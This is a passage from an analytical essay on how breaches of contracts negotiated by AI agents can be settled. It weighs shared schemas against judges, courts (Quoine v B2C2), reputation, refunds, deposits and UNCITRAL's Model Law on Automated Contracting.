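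### A weak thesis and a strong one

Two different conclusions are easy to confuse here:

- **The weak thesis:** the parties need a common way to decide whether a breach occurred, and one side's word isn't enough. It could be a definition, a program, a named judge or a court.
- **The strong thesis:** the parties need a common formal schema, with semantics that software can apply, and they must agree on it in advance.

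PeerReview and FairSwap fit the strong thesis because their users accept a reference program or a file description beforehand. But two examples of this method working don't rule out other methods.

The weak thesis follows almost directly from premises 1 and 2 and may look obvious, but it is worth stating because A2A on its own doesn't satisfy it. A2A has no rule for settling the disagreement when a server reports a task as "completed" and the client finds the work unacceptable.

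### Agreeing on a judge instead of a meaning

Two companies can disagree about every term in a contract and still agree on who will settle their disputes. If both accept in advance that analyst A's decision is final, analyst A can choose between F and G. The choice might be wrong, but it is still a verdict from someone who trusts neither side, so premise 1 holds. The objection is therefore to premises 5 and 6, because the companies never shared an interpretation and nobody wrote one in code.

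To appoint analyst A, the companies would still have to agree on which questions the analyst may decide, what evidence counts, and what happens if the analyst doesn't reply. That is less to agree on than a whole contract, and the same wording can be used for reports, logos and software.

The main disadvantage of relying on a judge is that the judge decides after the event. On the morning of 15 March, the supplier wants to know whether delivering at noon will meet the deadline, but analyst A hasn't ruled yet. The supplier could deliver a day early to be safe. It would lose little time doing this for one report, but a lot if it had hundreds of unclear deadlines. It could also ask analyst A for a ruling in advance, but that ruling would then be a definition both companies share, at least for this deadline.

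The companies also need a judge that neither of them controls, unlike the self-appointed evaluator that ERC-8183 allows.

So the objection refutes the strong thesis as a universal claim, but it doesn't refute the weak thesis, because a judge both companies accept is a shared way to decide.

### Vague contracts in court

Courts go further by ruling even when the parties haven't agreed on a judge or noticed that their contract was vague. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is a good test of how well this works for software, since programs made the disputed trades without human review.

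Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. On 13 April 2017, it changed some passwords but failed to update the program that supplied most of the exchange's orders. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders, so the orders on the exchange dwindled. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to ask for 10 bitcoin per ether, another cryptocurrency, when it found too few orders to calculate a price. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

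Two other users had borrowed ether to trade with. On 19 April, the exchange's software flagged them as possibly unable to repay their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin at the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Nobody disputed that the trades had taken place or at what prices. Much of the case turned on the meaning of two phrases:

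| Phrase | Quoine's reading | The court's reading |
|---|---|---|
| A filled order is "irreversible" | Users can't reverse a trade, but Quoine can | Nobody can reverse a trade |
| Quoine may cancel a trade at an "aberrant value" | A price about 250 times the market rate is aberrant | A value is aberrant if a system fault makes it differ from what the user intended |

The court also rejected a third reading of "irreversible", suggested by two legal scholars, under which users couldn't withdraw their instructions but the trades could still be undone.

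The "aberrant value" clause also failed for a simpler reason. The court held that it had never become part of the contract, because Quoine had put it in a risk statement uploaded to its website without telling users that their contract had changed. A hash of the statement could have proved what Quoine published and when, but not that the users were bound by it.

#### Mistakes about terms and mistakes about circumstances

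Quoine also argued that the trades were void because the two users had believed they were trading near the market price. The court treated this belief as a mistake about the circumstances around the contract rather than about one of its terms. The programs had set the prices as their designers intended, and the users' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly.

The court relied partly on an English case from 1871, in which a racehorse trainer refused to pay for new oats because he had wanted old ones. The trainer could refuse only if the seller knew that the trainer thought the contract promised old oats, not just that he thought the oats were old.

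The same distinction applies to the quarterly report. If the customer buys it hoping it will explain a fall in sales, and it doesn't, the customer was wrong about the circumstances and the contract stands. If the customer misunderstands which months "Q1" covers, the mistake concerns a term. Under the common-law rule the court applied, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows it. Otherwise, the law generally holds people to what their words gave the other side reason to believe. This general rule directly challenges premise 5, because it lets a court assign one meaning to a contract even when the parties understood it differently.

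The rule requires someone to have known about the mistake, which makes it hard to apply when two programs make the contract. The Singapore Court of Appeal considered the programmer's knowledge from the time of programming until the contract was formed. It asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and was trying to take advantage of that. The court answered no, because B2C2's programmer had mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect the firm from unexpected events.

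That reasoning depends on the programs being deterministic. A programmer who writes "10 bitcoin" has chosen the price, but nobody at the supplier chooses the sentences that a language model writes during a negotiation. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on the Singapore rule, focuses on non-deterministic systems that work without human involvement.

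#### What the court's verdict cost

Quoine v B2C2 shows that a court can reach a verdict despite vague prose, even on contracts between algorithms. This counts against the strong thesis that accountability requires a shared schema. The case is still consistent with the weak thesis, which requires only a common way to decide disputes, because the court provided one.

The verdict also took almost three years. The trades happened in April 2017 and the appeal judgment came in February 2020, with the amount of damages still to be decided. That delay may be acceptable in a dispute over 3,092 bitcoin, but not in one over a $4,000 report.

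The judges also interpreted the law differently. The trial judge treated the users' mistake as one about price, which is a term of the contract. The appeal court called this incorrect, though both courts ruled that Quoine had broken its contract. The five-judge appeal court decided the case by a majority of four, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). A legal system can function despite such disagreement because it has a rule for which judgment prevails. Two programs that disagree about a deadline also need such a rule, unless they can be made to agree from the start.

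### Reputation and repeat business

One objection to premise 1 is that the threat of lost business can keep a supplier honest without a verdict from a third party, because a customer who thinks a promise was broken can simply stop buying. Suppose the supplier earns $500 from each report and expects to sell this customer 12 more. Breaking one promise to save $1,000 could cost it $6,000 in later profit, and the loss could be greater if other customers hear about it.

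Public ratings may not need a common standard either. One customer might care about punctuality and another about charts, but if 190 out of 200 would use the supplier again, that is useful for the next customer to know. The catering experiment by Sajja and colleagues also gives the objection some support, because agents broke fewer contracts when they expected to deal with the same partner again.

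Misunderstandings make this less reliable. Suppose that on each order there is a 5% chance that the customer sees a breach and leaves, even though the supplier kept its promise as it understood it. The chance of this happening within 12 orders is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The two could talk and forgive each other, as people in business often do, but the supplier can't clear its name with strangers who don't know which deadline applied.

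Tewolde and colleagues found that visible records of past behaviour increased cooperation less than contracts did. But their games allowed only clear actions such as "cooperate" and "defect", so the agents never had to argue over whether a partner had defected. Reputation may work less well in practice than these results suggest, or better if customers are forgiving.

Agents can also distort a reputation more easily than people can. Otsuka and colleagues warn that an operator can run hundreds of copies of an agent on one credential and use them to inflate the agent's standing. They propose treating identity as a confidence score that would fall when an agent's observed behaviour departs from what it declared. Such a score could warn a customer early, but software would need a rule for comparing observed behaviour with what was declared. The noon delivery, for example, would lower the score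 under G but not under F.

Reputation can therefore replace a verdict as an incentive to behave well. But if accountability includes having one's conduct judged against a standard, a supplier that only loses customers hasn't been held to account, even if it behaves well as a result. Many customers wouldn't mind, since they care more about getting good reports than about verdicts.

### Refunds and deposits

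The companies could also avoid a verdict by making fault irrelevant. The supplier could let the customer reject the report for any reason within 14 days and get its $4,000 back. The companies would then not have to decide whether the analysis was sound or whether a noon delivery was late. Like reputation, this arrangement counts against premise 1.

A refund guarantee works best when the seller can take the goods back or loses little on each refund. A customer that has read a report can't return what it learned. If 10% of customers keep the information and claim a refund anyway, the supplier has to charge about $4,444 per report to receive an average of $4,000, so honest customers pay about $444 more.

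A deposit can discourage such claims. Suppose the customer puts the $4,000 price and a $4,000 deposit into a smart contract, and the supplier also puts in a $4,000 deposit. The contract releases the money only when both confirm they are satisfied. If they never agree, all $12,000 stays locked.

Both sides then have a strong reason to settle, but the result depends on who can wait longer rather than on who kept the promise. A customer that receives a worthless report loses $4,000 if it confirms and $8,000 if it refuses, so it might confirm. A large customer could also afford to leave the money locked for a year, which might force a small supplier to accept a discount on a good report.

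If the supplier loses its deposit only when it breaches, somebody still has to establish the breach, which was the original problem. In UMA, for example, a vote decides which side gets the bonds.

Even a no-fault refund requires some shared definitions. The companies might disagree about whether the 14 days begin at upload or when someone opens the file. But they need to agree only on that time limit, not on everything a good report should contain. For cheap digital services, where a seller can afford some dishonest refund claims, a no-fault refund seems a better solution than a detailed schema.

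### Liability whatever the agent meant

The law can also hold a company responsible for its agent regardless of what the agent understood. An Ohio statute, reproduced in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew of its terms. If the supplier is liable for whatever its agent promises, the agents may not need to share an interpretation. This is an objection to premises 5 and 6.

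The Model Law on Automated Contracting takes a similar approach. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, or UNCITRAL (2025), published it with a guide as a template for national legislation. It covers both deterministic systems and systems such as language models, and has no force in a country until that country enacts it. Its main rules for the two companies would be these:

| Article | Rule | In the report example |
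|---|---|---|
| 5 | A contract isn't invalid just because no person reviewed its formation | The agents' agreement can bind both companies |
| 6 | A contract isn't invalid just because its terms are in computer code | The six-line condition can be part of the contract |
| 7 | An action belongs to whoever the parties' agreed procedure identifies, or otherwise to the person who uses the system for that purpose | The supplier can't say that its agent made the promise on its own |
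| 10 | Using an automated system is no excuse for breaking the law, unless the law provides otherwise | A software error doesn't by itself excuse a late report |

These rules determine which party made a promise but don't settle how to interpret it. According to UNCITRAL's guide, Article 6 leaves the interpretation of terms to other law. The guide also notes that code often only carries out a contract whose terms are written elsewhere. If a court decided that the words "by March 15" were the contract term, the program that tests the deadline field might be enforcing something other than the contract.

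Article 7 similarly separates attribution from liability. Once the law attributes the promise to the supplier, a court still has to decide whether the supplier broke it. Even if the supplier accepted liability without fault, so that a power cut or a subcontractor's error was no defence, the companies would still need to know whether noon counted as late.

#### Actions that nobody expected

Article 8, which countries may leave out, deals with surprises. Normally, a company that uses an automated system bears the risk of what it does. Under this article, the other party can't rely on an action if two conditions hold:

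- The company that used the system couldn't reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it.

Suppose the supplier's agent offers the report for $40, when the customer has paid $4,000 for every earlier one. The customer should probably realise that the supplier didn't expect this, so the customer couldn't hold the supplier to the offer. The two deadlines are a harder case, because an agent could plausibly agree to either and the customer has no particular reason to think that G surprised the supplier. Article 8 would give neither company a way out, and a court would have to interpret the record.

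UNCITRAL considered adding guidance on how to determine a party's state of mind when it acts through software, but left the question to judges. The model law therefore doesn't settle how Singapore's test of the programmer's knowledge should apply to a language model.

It does encourage companies to agree on attribution and unexpected actions in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft of standard terms for contracts between businesses that use automated systems. UNCITRAL and the European Law Institute are collaborating on the work, and the Institute had not approved the draft as of May 2026.

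#### Finding the company responsible

Otsuka and colleagues are more pessimistic about liability. They write that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents, whereas UNCITRAL assumes that existing contract law is mostly adequate. They also argue that no deployed protocol can prove which person authorised an action after three or four steps of delegation, and that systems of many agents will remain "fundamentally unaccountable" until one can.

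This claim seems too strong for broken contracts. The customer doesn't need to trace the research firm's agents, because the supplier remains responsible for the report. It also matters little which of the supplier's agents made the promise. A survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues found that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared access keys, which can make individual agents hard to tell apart, but each organisation is still responsible for all of its own agents.

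Their concern is more serious for people outside the contracts. If an agent three steps down the chain leaks the address of one of the customer's buyers, the buyer may have no contract with the company that ran the agent and no way to find out which company it was. The buyer needs a reliable record of who delegated what to whom, which a schema for deadlines and deliveries wouldn't provide.

### When the terms must be in code and agreed beforehand

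Premise 6 contains two claims, and the case for agreeing beforehand is the stronger. In January, neither company knows whether the report will be early or late, so both can choose a sensible deadline without much at stake. At noon on 15 March, the supplier gains from F and the customer from G, and neither has a reason to give way. The companies can postpone agreement only on terms that they leave to a judge, such as "sound analysis".

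Whether the terms need to be machine-readable depends largely on the cost of disputes. If 1% of agreements end in a dispute and a human judge charges $2,000, disputes add an average of $20 to each agreement. That is only 0.5% of the price of a $4,000 report, so the companies could manage with prose and a good analyst, but it is four times the price of a $5 data lookup. A program that settled most disputes for a few cents would make a large difference for lookups, although many customers would rather take a refund or give up than dispute $5.

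Premise 6 is much harder to avoid when software has to act before anyone can judge. In AP2, the credential provider must decide whether a payment is within the buyer's limit before it releases a payment token. A court could later decide that the agent overspent and order compensation, but it can't stop the payment. Software also has to act first in the check on delegated permissions that Otsuka and colleagues describe, and in a program that releases $4,000 from escrow as soon as a report arrives. Each needs a rule that software can apply at that moment, and if the companies have different rules in mind, the software will apply the one in its code.
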